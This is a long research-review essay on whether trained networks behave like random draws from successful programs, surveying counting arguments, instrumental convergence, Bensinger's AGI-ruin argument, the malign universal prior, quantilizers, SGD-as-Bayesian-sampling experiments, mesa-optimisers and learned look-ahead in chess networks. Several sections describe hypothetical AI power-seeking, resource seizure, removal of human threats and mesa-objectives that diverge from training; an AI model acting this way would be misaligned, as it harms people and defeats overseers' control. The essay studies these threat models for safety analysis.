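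According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide the outcomes, as in Bertrand's paradox.

The parody also applies to the 2018 post. If all functions are weighted equally, a classifier that labels the given cat pictures correctly would do no better than chance on new ones. The author can avoid this by weighting programs by length, because a short rule that fits many pictures will often fit others. But then accuracy on new pictures is common among the programs that pass, even though nobody tested for it. So the claim that most minds lack whatever nobody selected for fails under the weighting the author chose to defend it.

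Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay thought it refuted only a crude kind of counting. Simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings, so someone who counts parameter settings instead of functions will expect networks to generalise. One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, but the machine stops reading once it has a complete instruction. A behaviour that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 10 bits free and appears in 1,024 strings, while one that takes 13 bits appears in 128. Counting every string equally gives the same 8 to 1 ratio as halving a behaviour's weight for each extra bit it takes to specify.

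This rescues counting but makes the argument much harder to use. Another commenter asked what counting still added once everything had a weight. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, most guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The answer was that everyone needs some measure, and that under every reasonable one, most goals differ from what humans want. In a similar discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A particular selection process can reliably find a property that is extremely rare in the set, and this seems to me the right lesson for Go programs as well.

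### Random plans and programs that reason

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses a random draw from a constrained set to argue that powerful AI is dangerous. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as running a human brain quickly on a computer. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, whoever or whatever wrote it. He argues that a goal that hard usually requires capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, and that plans are likelier to succeed if they include steps to collect resources and remove threats. Those steps endanger humans, who are made of useful material and could interfere with the plan.

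The draw is nearly the same as the 2018 author's, but the test is far more demanding. Bayes' rule shows what the argument needs. Among successful plans, the odds that a plan contains a given step are

odds before the test × P(success | step) / P(success | no step)

A step that takes 20 bits to write appears in about one in a million random plans. It becomes common among successful plans only if it makes success around a million times more likely. Gathering resources might do that when the goal is to emulate a brain, since plans without it may almost never work. Seizing computers clearly doesn't when the goal is to win a game of Go, because a list of legal moves is enough to win.

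Bensinger concedes in a footnote that random plans don't approximate machine-learning systems particularly well. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected to a similar phrase about sampling from all networks with low error, and said that "simple" networks with low error would be more accurate.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that reasoning agents could take over a length-weighted draw even when the task is only to predict data. A participant in the 2018 thread summarised this argument as the claim that "consequentialists probably dominate the universal prior". Consequentialists here are agents that choose actions for their results. The universal prior is the length-weighted distribution over all programs. To predict with it, one keeps the programs whose output matches the data so far and combines their predictions, giving shorter programs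 more weight.

Christiano restates the argument in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple physics. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later exposition, gives the Game of Life as an example of very simple rules with very rich consequences. Life may evolve in some of these universes and build extremely long-lived civilisations. Their inhabitants could discover that their physics is a suspiciously short program, infer that someone elsewhere may be using it to make predictions, and work out which events in their universe the program might output. They could then arrange those events to match the data the outside user has seen, and later change the predictions to suit themselves.

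Such a program competes with the one the user wants, which might simulate our universe and pick out the feed from one particular camera. The shorter of the two is more likely to be drawn. Christiano thinks the rival would often be shorter, because a camera that nobody built for this purpose is hard to locate, while the inhabitants can put their message wherever a short rule would find it. If they decide at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying, this adds only about seven bits to the rival program.

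Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants cannot know which events count as output. If 80 instructions govern the output and each has three equally likely settings, there are 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and even very intelligent inhabitants could only guess. Christiano answered that they can ignore the output rules that nobody could control and write to many of the others at once, so they don't need to guess a single rule. He added that rules that happen to read one ordinary camera are even rarer than the rules the inhabitants can write to.

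Christiano's argument about the universal prior, whether or not it is right, doesn't carry over to AlphaGo Zero. It requires programs with no limit on their running time, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network has a fixed number of layers and could not simulate a universe with a history. Belrose and Pope make a similar point about neural networks in general. The argument is still awkward for the 2018 author, who wanted to rely on a natural length-based distribution, because if Christiano is right, agents with goals of their own appear in that distribution without anyone selecting for them.

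### Selection measured in bits

Filtering is itself a kind of optimisation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way of saying how much. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take

bits = log₂(1 / share)

The second-best of eight outcomes scores two bits of optimisation, because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good. If one program in 1,024 passes a test, drawing at random from those that pass applies at least 10 bits of selection. Calling AlphaGo Zero a random draw from the good Go programs therefore still implies a great deal of optimisation, because good Go programs are a tiny fraction of all programs.

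The number of bits depends on the starting distribution, as the draw does. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" is supposed to mean in the definition of a one-in-a-million result. The measure also doesn't reflect how a search reached its result. In the row of cells, filtering and climbing both end in the 10% that pass, for 3.3 bits each, but their results are distributed very differently. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the measure doesn't include the number of attempts either. Guess-and-check needs about a thousand tries for 10 bits and a million for 20, while a search that can follow a slope may need far fewer.

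Bits do make the 2018 author's reassurance more precise. If a test accepts a share 2^(−k) of the prior, then for any property Q,

P(Q | pass) ≤ 2^k · P(Q)

because the programs that have Q and pass cannot outweigh all the programs that have Q. Suppose one program in a million has some dangerous property. After a 10-bit test, at most about one in a thousand of the survivors has it. After a 20-bit test, the limit is above 100% and rules out nothing. A filtered draw is thus fairly safe when the test is easy and the property is rare to begin with, and the author did specify "relatively simple criteria". Playing Go at a superhuman level is not a simple criterion.

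The same arithmetic gives some support to the post's claim that a random mind will do no more than the test requires. If one program in 1,024 passes a test and one in a million passes a stricter version, only about one in a thousand of the programs that pass the first would pass the second. When better programs are that much rarer, a program drawn at random from those that pass a test will rarely do much better than the test requires.

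### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, also of MIRI, designed a decision rule that lies between random choice and maximisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of some base distribution γ. The base distribution might reflect how likely a human would be to take each action. Ties aside, the rule is

Q(a) = γ(a) / q for actions in the top share q, and 0 for the rest

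With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and it approaches a maximiser as q approaches zero. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 applies 10 bits of selection to its actions.

Taylor's main result limits how much harm the rule can do. Let c(a) be any measure of harm that is never negative, including one the designers didn't think of. No action's probability can rise above its base probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so expected harm can't rise by more than that either. On average, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If one human action in 10,000 would be a disaster, the 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 0.1% chance of choosing one, and the 0.01-quantilizer at most 1%. Among all rules that meet a given limit of this kind, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

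MIRI suggests that quantilizing could help with convergent goals. If seizing resources is very unlikely under the base distribution γ, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, even where a maximiser would. But this depends on the choice of γ, and the guarantee weakens over repeated choices. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer can make an action at most 8 times as likely as it is under γ. For two separate choices the limit is 64, and a game of Go has hundreds of moves. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also counts quantilizers among retargetable decision rules, meaning that changing a parameter can redirect the outcome.

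The filtered draw is a quantilizer that chooses programs instead of actions. Its base distribution is the prior, its utility is the test score, and q is the share that passes. Each of the 100 cells starts at 1% probability, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can give no cell more than 10%, but climbing to the nearest passing cell gives the lone peak 45%. Taylor's guarantee would therefore apply to AlphaGo Zero only if gradient training behaved like a filter. Even then it would guarantee almost nothing, because so few networks can play Go this well.

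## Whether gradient training behaves like random sampling

Filtering and climbing gave very different results on the row of 100 cells, but this may not hold for neural networks. Researchers can test real networks directly by checking whether the chance that SGD finds a particular function is close to the chance that random parameters express that function, given that those parameters fit the training data.

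Suppose S is a training set and f is a function that fits it. For random parameters, the chance is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that a freshly initialised network computes f, and P(S) is the probability that it fits S at all. This is the filtered draw again, with all the parameter settings that compute the same function added together. (The B stands for Bayes, because updating on S by Bayes' rule gives the same answer.) For training, the chance is P_SGD(f | S), the share of random starting points from which SGD ends at f. P_B depends on how much of the parameter space f occupies, and P_SGD on how much of the space leads to f.

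If the two probabilities are close, the network's architecture and the data largely determine what training produces, and the random-draw view describes training fairly well. If they differ, SGD favours some solutions for reasons other than how common they are.

### What random parameters compute

According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2018 that untrained networks with random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that the exact distribution of the parameters made little difference.

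A commenter on the article *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* described an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if xa + yb + z is above zero. The parameters x, y and z are random numbers between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible functions, so if they divided the parameter space equally, each would take up about 6% of it.

| Function | Share of parameter space |
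|---|---|
| Always yes | 13/48 (27%) |
| Always no | 13/48 (27%) |
| Yes if a or b is 1 | 2/48 (4%) |
| Yes if a and b are both 1 | 1/48 (2%) |
| Yes if exactly one of a and b is 1 | 0 |

The two functions that ignore their inputs take up more than half the space. The last function is also easy to describe, but this network cannot compute it with any parameters. A function that takes up a lot of space is therefore likely to be simple, but a simple function may take up little space or none. Chris Mingard has made the same point in reply to critics. In the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, he also agreed that the length of the shortest program is not the best measure of simplicity here, which is another way a draw over networks differs from a length-based draw over programs.

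### One network, trained a million times

Mingard and colleagues then compared P_B with P_SGD. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting points, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. After each run, they recorded the network's answers on 100 test images, treating each distinct list of answers as a different function. The network can produce any of the roughly 10^30 possible lists while still fitting the training images.

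The filter was impractical for this problem because random parameters would almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers used a Gaussian process instead. When a layer is very wide, the network's output for an image is the sum of many small random contributions, and such sums follow a normal distribution. The outputs for several images follow a joint normal distribution, whose correlations depend only on the images and the network's layout. Given the 10,000 training outputs, standard formulas yield the distribution of the 100 test outputs. The researchers drew from that distribution a million times instead of guessing parameters. The method is exact only for infinitely wide layers, and it needs a further approximation with the loss function that most classifiers use.

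The two methods gave similar results. Trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and draws from the Gaussian process got 1.61% wrong. The same few tens of functions, out of 10^30, accounted for 90% of the results under both methods, and each function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for images of clothing, film reviews (with a different type of network and 45,000 training examples) and a small set of radar data. They also found them with four variants of SGD.

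Mingard and colleagues attribute the match to the range of P_B, which varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude. In the row of cells, the climb made the lone peak 4.5 times as likely as the filter did. A distortion of that size would hardly show among functions whose shares of the space differ by factors of billions. If this explanation is right, the match should be worse when the shares are less unequal. Mingard and colleagues tested this by giving 20% of the training images random labels. The average error was then 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the draws from the Gaussian process but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended in functions that the sampling never produced.

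Even with correct labels, the paper reports "second order differences" that depend on the details of training. One such detail is batch size, which has no counterpart in random sampling. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. These effects are tiny compared with differences of hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the larger batches more than doubled the number of mistakes.

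### Guess-and-check on small problems

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues drew random parameters until a network fit the training data, using problems small enough for this to be practical. They called the method guess-and-check. They also named the volume hypothesis, which in its general form is that networks that do well on new data occupy more of the parameter space than those that do badly, and that training finds them mainly for this reason. Their sampled and trained networks were about equally accurate on new images.

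Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to a poor choice of starting parameters. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, which is too large a range for SGD to work well. It makes the network's outputs so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then shrink to almost nothing, so training nearly stops while the boundary between the two classes is still close to the training images.

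Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small image network, on the task of telling the digit 0 from 7 with only 16 training images. For each method and each choice of starting parameters, they collected 2,000 networks that fit those images.

| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting parameters between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting parameters | 96.3% |

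The range the weights were drawn from made no real difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the answers. With properly initialised weights, SGD made less than a quarter as many mistakes as guess-and-check.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted all 16 images. SGD improved almost all of them, and they ended up much like networks trained from the usual random start. The accurate networks that SGD reaches must therefore be a small minority of the networks that fit the images.

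Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network, using three network designs and two image datasets. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guess-and-check did about equally well at every width. The share of random networks that fitted the data did not change with width either. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Extra layers made guess-and-check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so the effect of depth seems to come from the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

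These results look inconsistent with those of Mingard and colleagues, perhaps because the problems differ enormously in size. A rule that answers at random fits 16 images about once in 65,000 tries and 32 images about once in four billion, so guess-and-check is impractical for much larger training sets. Many functions fit 16 images, which gives SGD plenty of room to favour some of them. With 10,000 images, a few functions may dominate whatever the method, and Mingard and colleagues did find that the match became closer as they went from 1,000 training images to 20,000. Peleg and Hein suggest another difference, that a Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so doesn't describe practical networks. But their own sampled networks hardly changed with width, so I doubt that width explains much of the gap.

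### The neighbourhood of a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can still estimate how much space one solution occupies. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and move its parameters in a straight line until its behaviour has changed by a set amount. The limit is a KL divergence of 0.01 nats between the two networks' output probabilities, a small difference. Repeating this in many directions maps out a neighbourhood of networks that behave almost identically. If r is the distance to the edge in a given direction, n is the number of parameters and A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, then

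volume = (A / n) · average of rⁿ over all directions

Scherlis and Belrose mostly weight each point by its probability under the distribution of starting parameters, so the result is the probability that a random initialisation would land in the neighbourhood.

The volume is hard to estimate because the radius r is raised to the power n, the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a 1% longer radius makes rⁿ larger by a factor of about 10^4,321. Almost all of the volume therefore lies in a few long directions that random sampling will practically never hit. Scherlis and Belrose sample more often in directions where the behaviour seems to change slowly, then correct for the uneven sampling. They can find these directions with little extra computation from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. Their estimates may still be much too low, but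 the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most one in 10^m.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of landing in the neighbourhood at about one in 10^360,000,000. Each factor of ten is 3.32 bits, so this is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per parameter. The estimate covers only one neighbourhood, and others contain networks that behave the same way. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. The share of networks that predict text equally well must be larger than this probability, by an unknown amount. Even so, the estimate rules out guess-and-check as a practical way of finding such a model.

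Scherlis and Belrose also tested the volume hypothesis's prediction that a network that does worse on new data will have a smaller neighbourhood. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters in the normal way, and a second "poisoned" one with an extra term in its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones and ended with the smaller neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller after about 30,000 steps, when the two networks' errors on new images also diverged.

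This experiment supports the claim that networks which do well on new data occupy more space. It is weaker evidence on whether SGD picks solutions in proportion to their space, because the experimenters deliberately pushed SGD towards a solution that does badly on new data. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the hypothesis and say that confirming any specific version needs more research. A direct test would measure how large a set of starting points leads to a given behaviour, and they suggest a way to attempt this.

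### Stronger and weaker versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose separate several versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior, so that the probability density at any parameter setting depends only on its starting probability and its loss. They think this is probably false for real networks, because it fails even inside a single low-loss valley.

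In a network with two parameters, x and y, and a loss of ½(10x² + y²), the loss is ten times as steep along x as along y. Gradient descent shrinks x in proportion to e^(−10t) and y in proportion to e^(−t), where t is the training time. If many runs start with equal spread in both directions, then at t = 1 they are about 8,100 times as spread out along y as along x. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is only about three times as wide along y as along x. Adding equal noise in every direction would eventually match the posterior's proportions, but SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions. Some training methods do sample from the posterior in theory, but they would take unrealistically long to reach it.

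The between-basins version ignores what happens within a valley. It holds that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the starting probability of the whole neighbourhood that contains it. Scherlis and Belrose consider this more realistic, along with a still weaker version that compares two regions, A and B, with equally low training loss:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

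Here P(A) is the probability that training ends in A, and the density is P(A) divided by the volume of A. The strong version of the claim is that the last term is zero. The weaker version is only that the volume term is larger than the density term.

This last claim guarantees little, as the row of cells shows. Let A be the lone peak and B the plateau of nine cells. The volume term favours the plateau by a factor of 9, and the density term favours the peak by a factor of about 7.4, so the weaker version holds. Yet a climb still ends at the peak far more often than the filter selects it. The 2018 argument depends on something closer to the between-basins version, because it infers how likely a trained system is to have a property from how common that property is in the set.

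### Which regions training can reach

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, have a theory of how SGD departs from the posterior. It relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the standard tightens:

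V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where V(ε) is the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. With two parameters and a loss of x² + y², λ is 1, so a standard 100 times as strict leaves 1/100 of the volume. If the loss is just x², then y makes no difference, λ is ½, and 1/10 of the volume remains. Solutions with a small λ therefore keep more of their volume, and the theory treats them as simpler.

As *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses, singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to connect the two by comparing SGD late in training to a particle drifting through porous rock. How fast it spreads depends on λ and on how freely it can move through the region. In a region where this rate, D, is roughly constant, they derive a long-run distribution for the parameters w:

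p(w) ∝ e^(−γL(w)/D)

where L is the loss and γ is a constant. This is a tempered version of the posterior, meaning one whose probabilities have all been raised to some power and then rescaled. If a posterior gives two solutions 80% and 20%, for example, squaring turns these into 94% and 6%, while taking square roots turns them into 67% and 33%. In the theory, the power depends on how easily SGD can move around the region. SGD ends up in some regions more often than the posterior implies, because it can't reasonably reach the others.

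To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two classes of points in an artificial data set, and compared the results with an approximate sample from the posterior. One cluster of solutions was more common under SGD than in the posterior, but the two distributions almost coincided after the correction for tempering. However, the correction depends on a length scale, which they chose to give the best fit, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The theory also assumes that training uses plain SGD with large batches and settles into a long-run distribution, which the published abstract qualifies with "if it exists".

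If the theory is right, the random-draw view has to account for how easily training can reach different programs, as with the row of cells. But the theory doesn't identify which properties of behaviour are easy to reach.

### Whether the small differences matter

A critic of Mingard's work raised a more basic problem in an online discussion. The critic thought that most properties relevant to safety depend on the second-order differences between training and random sampling. Suppose someone asks GPT-3, a 2020 language model, a nonsense question it has never seen. The resemblance between training and sampling may explain why the output is in English rather than random characters, but the second-order differences could determine whether the output is an answer or an objection that the question makes no sense.

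The MNIST experiment gives this objection some support. About 2.3% of the million trained networks computed functions that never appeared in a million draws from the Gaussian process. These functions may differ from the common ones in only a few answers, but they show that a function that is very rare under sampling can be much less rare under training. This matters because the 2018 author's reassurance depended on convergent goals staying rare.

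Mingard and his co-author Joar Skalse have replied to critics. Skalse described their main claim as a rough one, that SGD finds functions with a probability approximately proportional to their volume, and said "Bayesian" was one way of putting it. He added that training for longer after reaching zero error made little difference, and that other researchers had applied Gaussian processes to much larger image networks. He conceded that SGD's resemblance to random sampling depends on how training starts, and that there would be no resemblance if every parameter began at zero.

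Another critic objected that networks trained by SGD learn features, such as a unit that detects cars, while an infinitely wide network, as the Gaussian process describes it, cannot. Mingard answered that the Gaussian process is only used to measure volumes. He argued that sampling just the last layer, on top of random earlier layers, gives the same distribution of functions on average as sampling the whole network. In his view, learning features lets a network be smaller but doesn't change which functions it tends to find. The critic saw no reason why a wide sampled network and a narrow trained one should tend to find the same functions.

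Mingard thought it sensible to start by assuming that training still approximates sampling in large networks, since he knew of no good reason for SGD to develop a strong bias of its own only at scale. But he said he would fully accept his own account of features only after a rigorous comparison of sampled and trained networks of finite width. Peleg and Hein later made such a comparison on very small problems, and the results went against him.

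None of these replies really answers the point about safety. A rough proportionality over hundreds of orders of magnitude is good evidence that a trained Go network will play sensibly in positions it has never seen, but weak evidence about a property that only some good players have. An error of a factor of ten in either direction could determine whether that property is rare or common.

### When the player produces its own data

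Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised learning, in which training examples and correct answers stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and the data change as its behaviour changes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning.

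They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the average reward of a policy and that of the best possible one. The data are complete attempts at a task, possibly gathered under earlier policies. To judge a new policy from old attempts, the theory reweights them, so that an attempt counts double if the new policy would have been twice as likely to produce it. The resulting posterior gives more weight to regions with a low value of

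F = nG + λ log n

where n is the number of attempts, G is the regret and λ is the learning coefficient. With few attempts, a simple policy can beat a better but more complicated one. The preference switches when n / log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. If the better policy has a regret that is lower by 0.1 and a λ that is higher by 100, the switch comes at about 9,100 attempts.

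Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a small game in which a mouse moves around an 11×11 grid to find cheese. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the games and could be anywhere in the others. A network with 15 convolutional layers learned to play by ordinary gradient training. It improved in three stages. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change while the estimated λ rose, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages across 25 networks.

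The order of the stages fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't compare how often SGD reaches each policy with that policy's probability under the posterior. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between SGD and the posterior is still an open problem. Their result shows that training can spend a long time on a simpler policy than the one that earns the most reward. A designer who stopped training in the middle stage would have a mouse that heads for the corner but usually finds the cheese anyway.

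The paper also suggests a link with instrumental convergence. In a system trained on many different tasks, one general habit of gaining resources or control might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each task. The posterior could then assign that habit a higher probability, even if it earned somewhat less reward. This is a conjecture, and the mouse game doesn't test it. If it is correct, the random-draw view could be right about training but wrong that no convergent behaviour would result. AlphaGo Zero would be a poor test of this because it trained on a single game.

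The theory doesn't account for self-play. The mouse's grid follows the same rules throughout training, whereas AlphaGo Zero's opponent and the moves it learns to imitate both change as its network improves. One could fix S as the last 500,000 games of a run and ask how often random parameters would match the search's moves in those games, but another run would produce different games. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with a random draw would therefore require both the probability of the games and the probability of a network given those games. None of these studies measured either for a system trained by self-play.

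## Whether trained game networks plan ahead internally

If most programs that play Go well plan ahead, a random draw from them probably will too. The random-draw view therefore offers no reassurance about a property that is common among good Go programs. If one random network in 100 plans ahead, and planning makes a network 100 times as likely to play Go well, then by Bayes' rule about half of the networks that play well are planners. Nobody has measured either number, but researchers have found that some networks trained to play chess or the puzzle game Sokoban represent future moves and use them to choose the present one.

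In the discussion of *Against Instrumental Convergence*, the participant who brought up backchaining, or reasoning backwards from a wanted outcome, expected it because a system that can reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise learns more from the same data and earns more reward, unless the problem is small enough for a lookup table. The participant thought a random mind was more likely to reason this way than to consist of a utility function and a separate maximiser.

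The post's author did not know whether 1% or 99% of random programs explicitly predict the future to reach their goals, but claimed that a random program is unlikely to have a motivational structure that leads to convergence, whether or not it makes such predictions. The author even thought there could be a brilliant chess player that does not prefer winning to losing. Finding look-ahead inside a network therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which also depends on what the look-ahead aims at and whether the network acts on the result.

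### Optimised systems and optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for an object that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Good results alone can't establish this, because it depends on how the system works internally.

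When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which only has to give good results during training. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for red things, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors.

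By this definition AlphaGo Zero as a whole is an optimiser, because of its hand-written tree search. Its network is a product of optimisation and may also be an optimiser. The network could also do something in between, such as representing one promising line of play without comparing it with any other, which would be look-ahead but hardly a search.

### Strong chess without a tree search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search. The training data contained 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a player was to win after a particular move. The network scores each legal move in a separate pass, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. No part of the program explores the positions that might follow.

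The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. For these two, the table compares the move-choosing network alone with the same system using 400 search simulations per move.

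| Player | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | – | 95.4% | – |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the new network's training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. But it could have learned patterns that usually indicate a good move, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, which it could recognise without looking ahead. Playing strength doesn't show whether a network looks ahead or relies on such patterns, so other researchers have examined what happens inside the networks.

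### Changing one square inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network without its tree search. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and has 15 layers. It stores a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Components called attention heads pass information from one square's list to another's.

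The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. A network that looks ahead would choose the knight move partly because of this rook move.

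Leela's last layer computes its preference for a move from the lists of the two squares involved. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store *future* moves in a similar way, so that h4's list would hold information about the rook move. They tested this as follows:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded how strongly it preferred the knight move.
2. They ran it on an altered position that differed only at h6, and saved all the numbers it computed.
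3. They ran it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer they replaced h4's list with the one from the altered position. They left every other list in that layer alone.
4. They compared the network's preference for the knight move with its preference in the first run.

To choose the altered positions, the team generated many small changes to each puzzle and selected ones that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. A network that works out the consequences of such a change should detect it, while shallow pattern matching mostly should not.

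As predicted, replacing the list for the third move's square did unusual damage. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 over all the puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most damaging square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%. In the example, the altered square h6 matters most in early layers, h4 in the middle and g6 at the end, as one would expect if the network works out the rook move and then uses it to decide on the knight move.

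Two other experiments make it less likely that h4 matters only because of the current position, without the network representing any move there. One attention head often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. The team also trained a simple readout, called a probe, to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

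These experiments do not show how common look-ahead is in ordinary play, because the team chose difficult puzzles that Leela solves. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, against 47% before filtering, and the effects are weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several.

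### How far the chess network looks, and when it ignores the result

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz found faint but detectable information about the seventh move, which is the player's own third move after the present one, and thinks that move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

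Cruz also found some sign that Leela compares lines. In 609 positions where Leela was split between two first moves, disturbing the square of one line's *third* move often made it favour the other line's first move, as one would expect if the later move counted in favour of its own line.

How strongly the head that Jenner and colleagues found responds depends on the type of position. It responds strongly when the opponent recaptures on the square of the player's last move and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds less when all three moves go to different squares, and hardly at all when the player recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. It also matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while a different head matters more in the others. However, it seems to follow the same rule for moves three to five and five to seven as for the first three, which looks more like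 a reusable step than a set of memorised sequences. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the numbers from each intermediate layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In thousands of puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but ended up choosing a different one. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate.

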